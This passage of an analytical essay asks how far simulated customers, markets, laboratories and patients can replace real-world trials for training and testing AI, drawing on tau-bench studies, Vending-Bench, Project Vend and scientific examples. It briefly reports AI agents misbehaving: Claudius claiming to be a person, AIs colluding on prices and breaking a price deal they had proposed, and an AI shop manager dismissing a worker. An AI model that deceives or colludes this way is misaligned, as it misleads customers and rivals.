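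## Simulated customers, users and markets

Unlike the validity of a proof, which software can check, a restaurant's success depends on people choosing to eat there. To train an AI restaurateur on a computer, a developer would have to simulate the customers. Reed holds that market data do not exist until people act, and takes up the writer Scott Alexander's suggestion that the only informative test would be to open a real restaurant. Reed notes that the economist Ludwig von Mises made the underlying argument before Hayek did.

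### Scattered knowledge, and knowledge that does not exist yet

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against central planning on the grounds that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived. For example, a shipper may earn a living from knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot give a planning board this kind of knowledge, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. Markets solve this problem with prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and manufacturers far away use less tin without knowing why it rose.

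Hayek's argument is about scattered information. Each fact already exists in somebody's head, and he granted that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the facts to match the market's solution. Better data collection would therefore weaken the argument. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI is already doing this by turning local knowledge into data that a company can copy and move. A local shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn such preferences from its sales records.

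Others think AI will face the same knowledge problem as central planners. DBx (2026), a blogger at Cafe Hayek, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which argues that productive knowledge is fleeting, hard to put into words, and held by people who gained it through their work. These are serious obstacles. People may refuse to share what they know, and last week's list of half-empty ships is useless today. But while these obstacles make the information hard to collect and keep current, they don't make it impossible to obtain.

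In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown. He pointed out that nobody would hold a contest if they knew the winner in advance. An economist could test competition in an artificial setting where they already knew all the facts to be discovered, but Hayek thought the result would hardly be worth the cost. A simulated market resembles that setting because its designers or its data have already fixed what the customers want.

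The economist James Buchanan gave the strongest version of this argument in *James Buchanan on “process” and the market order* (1982). He argued that people do not know what they will choose until they enter the market, so even an all-knowing designer could not work out the result beforehand. If he was right, simulation has a limit in principle that no amount of data could remove.

However, people can often predict a choice before anyone has made it. A shop can be confident of selling more umbrellas when it rains, even if the buyers had not thought about umbrellas beforehand. Buchanan's argument rules out certainty about free choices, but a developer needs only probabilities that are accurate enough for the purpose.

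A 2006 experiment shows how large the remaining uncertainty can be. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people download songs by unknown bands from a website. They divided most of the visitors among eight copies of the site, each of which showed how often its own visitors had downloaded each song. One song came first out of 48 in one copy and 40th in another. The songs most popular with visitors who could not see the counts rarely did badly, and the least popular rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. Because early downloads influenced later ones, even a perfect simulator could only have estimated the range of likely outcomes for each song.

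*Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) distinguishes using existing knowledge from creating new knowledge through innovation. The limit in principle probably matters most for innovation. A café chain that has changed its prices 500 times has good evidence about the next change, but much less about a drink that nobody has tasted.

### Customers who are too easy to serve

Developers already train and test customer-service agents on simulated people. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop, such as returning an air purifier. A language model usually plays the customer, following written instructions, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database.

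*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people in the United States with 31 language models in the role of the customer across 165 agentic tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers.

The conversations suggest why. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and gave further details when asked. That conversation took eight turns. On the same task, GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three. About 29% of people's messages were no longer than three words, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The researchers scored each such behaviour with

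200 · min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is how often the simulated customers show it and H is how often people do. A perfect match scores 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48. The team combined these scores with measures of how well success rates and satisfaction ratings agreed. The best simulator reached 76.0 out of 100 on this index, compared with 92.7 when the team compared groups of people with one another.

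Simulated customers also rated the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and by 18% for overall performance. The benchmark's own automated check often disagreed with people too. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, though some of them may have been wrong because they could not see the database. They also judged a third of the conversations that the check marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes.

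More realistic instructions did not solve the problem. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, it became less polite, as intended. But it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models that other teams had trained to imitate people produced success rates below the human figure, which the researchers attribute to poor role-playing rather than greater realism.

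The human conversations in this comparison were not quite real either, because the participants were paid to play roles. The team also used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which they played them badly. In a check of 51 conversations, it wrongly rejected six of the 40 acceptable ones. If it tended to reject people who were terse or confused, the true gap would be larger.

### Errors in both directions

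Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested GPT-4o as the agent on the same benchmark. They first changed only the model playing the customer. Across 115 shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed the simulated customer between tests could mistake that nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

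They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, with three at each of six difficulty levels based on how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. The simulated success rate therefore averaged 50% by design, compared with 45.2% with Americans. These averages are close because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Tasks that always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans, while those that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans.

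Chance may explain part of the error on the hardest tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the researchers used the same five runs to choose the tasks and to score them. Chance is less likely to explain the error on the moderate tasks. The simulated success rate across all 115 tasks was about 68%, so repeating the runs would probably have raised the 60% figure, moving it further from the human result.

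The simulation also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success, weighted by the number of attempts at each difficulty level, was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

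Both teams found simulated customers too polite, but their results seem to disagree about the direction of the errors. Zhou and colleagues found that simulation mostly inflated success, while Seshadri and colleagues found that it made the hardest tasks look harder than they were. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of tasks. An overall rate for the whole benchmark lets errors in opposite directions cancel, whereas a sample with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks gives the hardest ones more weight. The studies also used different agents and participants. Seshadri and colleagues had some success by asking simulated customers to be less polite, perhaps because they changed one behaviour at a time, while Zhou and colleagues tried to change many at once.

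Errors in simulation can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people playing customers. The agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer was usually at fault. The role-play may exaggerate this difference, because some participants caused failures by departing from their instructions, and real customers have no instructions. But real customers also misread questions and forget details, and an agent trained only with careful simulated customers will not learn to help them.

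Each team used only one agent in its tests with people, so the studies do not show whether tests with simulated customers would rank several agents correctly, as some robot simulators do with policies. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

### Digital twins of particular people

The simulated customers in these studies were given something to buy but no detailed information about a real person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model predicted each person's answers to a social survey and was right about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The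 researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported an accuracy of 85%. Models given only facts such as age, sex and race scored 71% on the same measure, so the interviews helped, but much of the accuracy did not depend on them.

Later tests were less encouraging. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University reported 19 studies of "digital twins" of real people, built from their answers to about 500 questions. The twins' answers to new questions were about 75% accurate, but their correlation with the people's own answers averaged only about 0.2. Twins built from demographic facts alone were just as accurate.

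High accuracy and low correlation are compatible because accuracy here measures how close a prediction is to the real answer on the scale. Suppose a third of people answer 3, a third answer 4 and a third answer 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Predicting 4 for everyone is wrong by an average of two thirds of a point out of a possible four, so it is 83% accurate, but it doesn't distinguish one person from another. A correlation of 0.2 means that the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.2² = 0.04).

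Groups are easier to predict than individuals, because errors about individuals can cancel out. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to predict the average effects of different messages and questions in 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. This kind of prediction may be enough for a shop setting a price, but a negotiator has to predict one person. Survey respondents also don't have to spend any money, and people who say they would buy something often do not.

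### A simulated shop and a real one

Vending-Bench, a benchmark from Andon Labs, tests whether an AI can run a simulated vending machine business. The AI orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the original version, from early 2025, a formula calculated sales from price, season and weather. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned $500 into $2,218 on average, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. However, the model was not reliable. In one run it mistakenly treated the business as closed, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

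Andon Labs and Anthropic then put a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a real shop, which consisted of a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's office. The AI shopkeeper, which they called Claudius, lost money. It sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. Customers also talked it into discounts. After one pointed out that almost everyone who used the shop qualified for the employee discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

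The simulation could not have revealed this weakness for discounts, because it generated sales with a formula and had no customers who could haggle. Anthropic suspects that Claude gave in because its training had made it too eager to help. The simulation had given some warning that models could become badly confused over long periods. In the real shop, Claudius claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer.

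Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better software and branches in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI, acting as chief executive, helped less. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused.

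Some new failures involved law and authority. The two AIs were ready to fix a price for onions months in advance, which an American law from 1958 forbids. Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After another employee made unsupported claims about a vote on the chief executive's name, Claudius announced that a member of staff had become chief executive. Many of the customers were trying to trick Claudius, so these incidents show what can go wrong but not how often it would with ordinary customers. The same limit applies to an incident described in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), in which Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an AI vending machine to give away its entire stock.

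Andon Labs has used real experience to improve its simulator, as the humanoid's developers did with theirs. By August 2025 it had installed seven real vending machines, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the newer benchmark includes hostile suppliers and delayed deliveries. In a competitive version, three AIs ran rival machines for a simulated year and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

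Results in real markets have been worse. Andon Labs also opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna, and Slashdot reported in September 2026 that the shop had few customers and was losing money. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written.

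In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs invent and run their own online businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 lost money. Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503.

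A trial with real customers can still be a poor measure. In the 77-hour trial, an AI could rank highly by spending almost nothing, and most human founders would probably have lost money too. The simulated vending machine has artificial customers, but it tests whether an AI can manage a business for a year.

### Human strategists and moving targets

An imperfect model of customers may be good enough, because human strategists have nothing better. Generals guess what an enemy will do, café owners guess what people nearby will eat, and both correct their guesses from a few observations. An owner who expects half the customers to order a new cake, but sells it to only two of the first 40, knows by the end of the day that the forecast was wrong. An AI could do the same if practice in simulation gave it a reasonable first plan.

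This reply assumes that the AI can learn from 40 customers. Claudius received clear feedback about its discounts but soon resumed them. In its second phase, much of the correction came from people changing its instructions and software. The models that ran Claudius are now a year or more old, and the 77-hour test was too short to show whether today's models can correct a failing business on their own.

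Narayanan raises a different difficulty in his conversation with Cotra. Running a company well means having an edge over other companies, but if an AI is good at it, rivals can use the same AI. Suppose an AI learns in a simulated town that charging $2.90 for coffee wins customers from cafés that charge $3. If every real café uses that AI, they will all charge $2.90 and none will gain customers from the others.

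Cotra agrees that success is relative and compares it to a Red Queen's race, in which everyone has to keep running to stay in place. But Cotra points out that human managers might be unable to compete without AI advice, even if no AI had an edge over the others. Narayanan expects this to happen too, gradually over decades.

Relative success does not by itself prevent training on a computer. Chess ratings are relative, and predict a player's average score against an opponent as

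1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A is the player's rating and R_B is the opponent's. A player rated 200 points higher can expect to score about 0.76 per game. AlphaZero improved by playing against copies of itself, and simulated companies could compete in the same way. In the vending contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, which nobody had written into the simulator as a strategy.

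But unlike chess, whose rules stay the same as players improve, a market can change as companies invent products and ways of selling that no existing simulator contains. AI may speed this up. Reed credits Herbie Bradley with the idea that using AI in the economy could change which tasks need doing, so developers would have to keep deploying it to find out what to train for next. A fixed simulation of a market would then go out of date partly because of the AIs trained in it. A company could still gain from practising in a simulation of last year's market, but it would need this year's sales figures to measure the gain.

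## Computer models in place of laboratory and clinical experiments

A simulated laboratory should not go out of date the way a simulated market does, because the laws that govern atoms stay the same, while markets change as companies learn. It can still be wrong without anyone noticing. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true, however well it fits the measurements.

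A mathematical proof is a closed system because it contains everything that bears on its conclusion. A model of groundwater is open because it depends on how easily water passes through the rock at every point, and engineers can measure this only where they have drilled. Modellers fill the gaps with assumptions. They often can't tell which assumption was wrong when a prediction fails, and even when one succeeds, they can't rule out that two wrong assumptions cancelled each other out.

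A simple formula shows how this can happen. Underground water moves at an average speed of

v = K · i / n,

where K measures how easily the rock lets water through, i is the slope of the water table, and n is the share of the rock taken up by connected pores. Suppose engineers observe pollution moving half a metre a day where the slope is 0.01. A model with K at 10 metres a day and n at 0.2 fits that observation, but so does one with K at 20 and n at 0.4. Both predict that the pollution will reach a village 500 metres away in 1,000 days. But the second model has twice as much water flowing through the rock, so the two disagree about how much a new well could supply. Measuring the speed of the pollution more precisely would not show which model is right.

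Modellers usually adjust such numbers until the model fits part of the data, then test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model typically fails this test and needs further adjustment, so the second set of data becomes part of the fitting. They prefer the term "confirmation", which comes in degrees. A model that makes many successful predictions of different kinds is more likely to be sound, but never certain to be. They suggest the same limits may apply to models in biology, economics and AI.

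Rykiel (1996) noted that in ecology some scientists considered validation essential and others considered it impossible. Much of this dispute is about what "validation" means. Oreskes and colleagues deny that anyone can show a model represents what actually happens in nature. Engineers usually mean only that a model is accurate enough for a stated purpose, and Rykiel favoured this meaning too. In that sense, both groundwater models could be valid for predicting when the pollution will arrive, but neither is yet valid for planning a well.

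This reply works best when a model is used for purposes close to those it was tested for. One example that concerned Oreskes and colleagues was a proposed nuclear waste store that must stay safe for thousands of years. An error too small to notice in 20 years of records could be large after 10,000 years. Anyone replacing an experiment with a computer model therefore has to ask how different the new case is from those already measured.

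### Certifying nuclear weapons without exploding them

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. Since then it has certified its weapons by combining simulations with the records of those tests and with smaller experiments on materials and parts. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, in 2001 the country's weapons laboratories began developing a common method for this, known as the quantification of margins and uncertainties. *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, by Goodwin and Juzaitis, presented it as a joint framework for the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories.

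The laboratories first identify the steps that have to go right for a weapon to work. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, uses the term "gate" for the range of acceptable values at each step. For example, the first stage of a weapon must release enough energy to set off the second. If Y is the energy that a simulation predicts and Y_min is the least that will be enough, the margin is

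M = Y − Y_min.

Scientists then compare M with U, the combined uncertainty in both numbers. They want the ratio M/U to be comfortably above 1.

Suppose the predicted energy is 100 in arbitrary units and the minimum is 70, a margin of 30. If the prediction could be wrong by 12 and the minimum by 9, the errors could add up to 21, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty would be about 1.4. If the errors are independent, the standard formula gives a combined uncertainty of √(12² + 9²), or 15, and the ratio rises to 2. The ratio therefore depends on a judgement about how the errors are related, as well as on the physics.

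An expert committee called the QMU method "sound and valuable" in the National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* (2009). According to the council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, Livermore reported that QMU had improved the laboratory's understanding of the W80 warhead and helped set priorities.

The method works well for existing weapons because scientists can estimate U by comparing their simulations with past explosions of the same designs. Most changes since those explosions are small, and scientists can study them separately. For instance, to learn how plutonium ages, they mixed a more radioactive form of it into samples so decades of damage built up in a few years.

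A new design may depend on something that the simulation leaves out. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons, two and a half times the prediction, because the designers had assumed that one ingredient would not contribute to the explosion. They could have calculated the effects of every uncertainty they knew about and still missed the mistake. Today's simulations are far better, but the more a new design differs from those already tested, the less past test records can show about what the simulation leaves out.

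This was a practical problem for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposed new design meant to make a return to underground testing less likely. Congress asked the National Research Council whether the laboratories could certify it by the same method, and the Council's *QMU and the RRW Program* addresses that question. The government ended the programme in 2009. The National Nuclear Security Administration has said that the main nuclear parts of a later warhead, the W93, will follow already tested designs. Designers can also choose a larger margin, so that the weapon would still work if the simulation were somewhat wrong.

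Nuclear certification shows that simulation can replace a very important physical trial for decades. But nobody has exploded one of these weapons to check, so confidence in the method comes from indirect evidence and expert judgement. The laboratories also have an easier task than scientists looking for new materials or medicines, because they are keeping a known object working, while a search for something new goes beyond the existing data.

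### Crystals that exist only in a calculation

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published the results of GNoME, a neural network that searches for new crystals. It looks for stable ones, which will not break down into other compounds. Chemists judge this from

Δ = E_crystal − E_rivals,

where E_crystal is the crystal's energy per atom and E_rivals is the lowest energy that the same atoms could have in any mixture of known compounds. If Δ is zero or negative, the crystal should be stable.

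DeepMind used GNoME to propose candidate crystals, then calculated their energies with a standard approximate method from quantum physics. It added the results to GNoME's training data and repeated the process. By the end, more than 80% of the candidates based on known types of structure were stable according to the calculations, up from less than 6% at the start. This rate measures how well one computer program predicted another's output, not how many of the crystals a laboratory could make.

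DeepMind reported that its GNoME model had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, including 381,000 that DeepMind considered the most stable. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. *From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review, uses similar numbers to illustrate the gap between prediction and synthesis. Nobody had tried to make most of the predicted crystals, so the low number does not mean that most attempts failed. It also does not show that the rest can be made, because the 736 are probably easier to make than average, since chemists had found ways to make them without GNoME's help.

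In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at the same time. A stable crystal may have no use, and many of the predictions closely resembled known compounds.

The calculations also assume a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. In a furnace, two similar elements may instead occupy the same set of positions at random. If each element fills half of those positions, the disorder lowers the free energy, the quantity that determines stability at a given temperature, by

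k · T · ln 2

per position, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this comes to about 0.076 electronvolts. If the ordered version has an advantage of 0.05 electronvolts per position at absolute zero, the disordered version will be the more stable one in the furnace. Chemists may already know it under another name.

This kind of disorder became central to a dispute about the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley. Its software chose target compounds from computer predictions and wrote recipes using the scientific literature. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and a machine measured the products with X-rays. Other software analyzed the X-ray patterns to determine whether each attempt had worked, and if it hadn't, the system tried another recipe. Also in November 2023, the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets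 in 17 days.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They counted 43 claimed discoveries and concluded that none was a new material. They found that the software often misread the X-ray patterns. It also ignored disorder, so several products that seemed to match a new ordered compound were probably known disordered ones. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better.

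The A-Lab tested its predictions on real powders, but the software used to analyze the results treated the crystals as ordered, as did the software used to make the predictions. A physical trial can correct a simulation only if its result is measured accurately, preferably by a method without the same error.

### What AlphaFold learned from

In the runaway AI story that Kevin Kelly criticised, the machine works out how proteins fold before it orders anything from a laboratory. Proteins are chains of amino acids whose function depends largely on the shapes they fold into. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, often within minutes, whereas measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

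AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 known examples rather than from the laws of physics. The examples came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971, so a few weeks of training relied on about half a century of measurements. AlphaFold also used the sequences of related proteins from many species. These contain clues to a protein's shape because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one during evolution often goes with a change in the other.

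The test of AlphaFold also relied on real measurements. Every two years, the organisers of the CASP contest collect protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and ask entrants to predict them. In 2020 AlphaFold's typical error was about the width of an atom. This is strong evidence because nobody could have trained on the answers. Many laboratories were already measuring structures for their own research, so the organisers could run the test without waiting for special experiments.

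Biologists still need to measure protein structures. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predicted structures with experimental data and found that about 10% of even the most confident predictions contained substantial errors. Some proteins also change shape as they work, and a single predicted structure may miss this. Still, a biologist can now start with a good guess for almost any protein, which saves much laboratory time.

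AlphaFold supports part of the case for simulation, since it shows that a learned model can replace many slow measurements. But it could do this because the measurements it replaced resembled earlier ones that scientists had recorded in a common format. No comparable archive exists for the effects on people of drugs that nobody has made before.

### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Drug developers usually test a new medicine in three phases. Phase I checks its safety in a small group, Phase II gives the first real indication of whether it helps patients, and Phase III tests it in a much larger group. A 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. About half of drugs usually succeed in Phase I, according to the economics publication ProMarket,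 while 40% is ordinary for Phase II.

Whether a 40% Phase II success rate is ordinary depends on the industry average it is compared with. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the research firm PitchBook put that average at 29%, which would make the AI result an improvement. But PitchBook noted that the AI companies had completed just ten trials. If four out of ten succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 74%, so the result is compatible with either an ordinary success rate or an improvement.

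More recently, Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found a similar pattern when comparing AI-enabled drug programmes at small biotechnology companies with other programmes at companies of similar size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I, a substantially higher rate than the others. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few programmes had completed Phase III to compare them. The sample was small, and the companies did not assign AI to programmes at random. Most used it to design molecules for known biological targets, so some of the advantage could come from choosing familiar targets.

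The difference between phases makes sense if AI is better at designing molecules than at understanding disease. A model can learn from chemists' long records of which molecules dissolve, reach the bloodstream or damage the liver. In Phase II, a drug may act on its target as intended and still fail because the target matters less to the disease than the drug's designers thought.

Better results in Phase I are valuable even if nothing else improves. Suppose 40% of drugs pass Phase II and 60% pass Phase III. Of 100 new molecules, 12 will get through all three phases if half pass Phase I, and 18 will if 75% pass. Companies would get 50% more drugs from the same number of molecules, though no trial would be shorter. IQVIA found that overall development times had grown to match the longest of the past decade.

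No AI-designed drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The most advanced is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the drug's target and to design the molecule. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The result was encouraging, but the highest-dose group had only 18 patients.

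Other candidates have failed in ways that their designers did not predict. The software company Schrödinger used simulation to help choose the molecule for a cancer drug, SGR-2921, but the harm became clear only when people took it. The company stopped developing the drug in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths.

### Diagnosing patients on paper

Medical AI has made faster progress in diagnosis, where developers can use past cases with known diagnoses. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates AI models to act like a panel of doctors. The study tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO started each case with a short summary and could ask questions or order tests. Another AI model revealed findings only when MAI-DxO requested them.

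*Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of difficult cases. Individual physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. A cheaper version scored 81% on the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated cost of comparable systems.

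These are large differences, and the format is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because the system had to decide what to ask. But the physicians worked alone, and in a hospital they would normally refer such difficult cases to specialists. The simulation also uses an AI model to make up plausible results for tests the original patient never had, so a mistake in that model's medical knowledge could mislead the system being tested or help it.

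Journals also select unusual cases with a definite answer, which makes it hard to measure false alarms. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and an AI detects it in 83% of those who have it but wrongly flags it in 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 patients, the AI would find about eight real cases and raise about 100 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. A test made up only of difficult cases with serious diagnoses could not measure this error rate.

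Records from ordinary hospital visits are a better guide. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested OpenAI's o1 model on real emergency cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct 67% of the time, compared with 55% for physicians. In one case, described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model correctly linked a patient's symptoms to their history of lupus. But doctors had already treated these patients, so nobody acted on the model's advice. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on new patients.

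An accurate system may do little good if doctors don't use it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in an emergency department where tired doctors stopped opening an accurate AI tool later in their shifts. A simulation that measures only the quality of the AI's answers would miss this, because it doesn't model whether doctors use the tool.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess and compare its assessments with those of physicians. The test would show how well it performs when patients forget details or describe them badly. Testing whether it makes patients healthier would require a different trial, in which only some patients receive care guided by the AI. If better diagnosis reduced deaths from 5% to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

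### Beginners in a real laboratory

Written tests can also be a poor guide to how much AI helps people with practical work. AI models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, and governments worry that they could help untrained people learn dangerous skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helped 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and those judging the results did not know who had used AI.

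Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant when all participants were counted. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial's results make a large benefit from AI unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

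The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have been released since. Its low completion rates are therefore a poor basis for predicting what people could do with a model from late 2026. The more lasting result is that the models' high scores on written questions did not give beginners a large advantage in the laboratory. Those tests measured the models' knowledge, but success in the trial also depended on whether beginners could ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the work by hand.

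### Making real experiments faster

Automated laboratories can speed up research without relying on a simulator's predictions. An AI chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the AI uses the result to help choose the next one. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a laboratory that measures chemical reactions continuously as they flow through a narrow channel. Earlier versions measured each reaction only after it finished. The new one could record data every half second and collected at least ten times as much data in the same time.

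In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find cheaper ways of making proteins outside living cells. Robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and GPT-5 used the results of each round to design the next. Because these were physical tests, GPT-5 could not succeed by exploiting a simulator's mistakes. The best mixture cut the cost by 40% compared with the previous record. People still had to prepare and load materials, and the team demonstrated the saving on only one protein.

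Automation removes the time between physical steps more easily than the time the steps themselves take. If a round of experiments takes p hours of unavoidable physical time and h hours of preparation, measurement and planning, then reducing h to h′ makes each round faster by a factor of

(p + h) / (p + h′).

Suppose a powder needs 12 hours in a furnace, and people spend another 36 hours on everything else. If robots and AI reduce the 36 hours to two, each round takes 14 hours instead of 48, which is about 3.4 times as fast. Eliminating the 36 hours entirely would make each round four times as fast. AI might exceed that limit by finding a reaction that needs less time in the furnace or by reaching its goal in fewer rounds.

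These laboratories could also improve simulators. Chemists rarely publish failed attempts to make a material, so models trained on the literature get few examples of what does not work. An automated laboratory can record every failure along with the exact conditions. As the A-Lab showed, these records are useful only if the software correctly identifies what the laboratory has made.

The approach suits experiments that are short, safe and easy for a machine to measure. It helps less with the later stages of development, such as scaling up production or testing whether a material survives years of use. IFP, an American policy institute that supports automated laboratories, notes that new materials have taken about 20 years on average to leave the laboratory, so making the first sample faster removes only part of the delay.

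## How much real-world feedback is needed and how fast it can be gathered

Tom Davidson and Tom Reed agree that AI will need some real-world data, but they disagree about how much and whether collecting it would take months or many years. Rough arithmetic shows which of their assumptions matter most.

### Where data could run short

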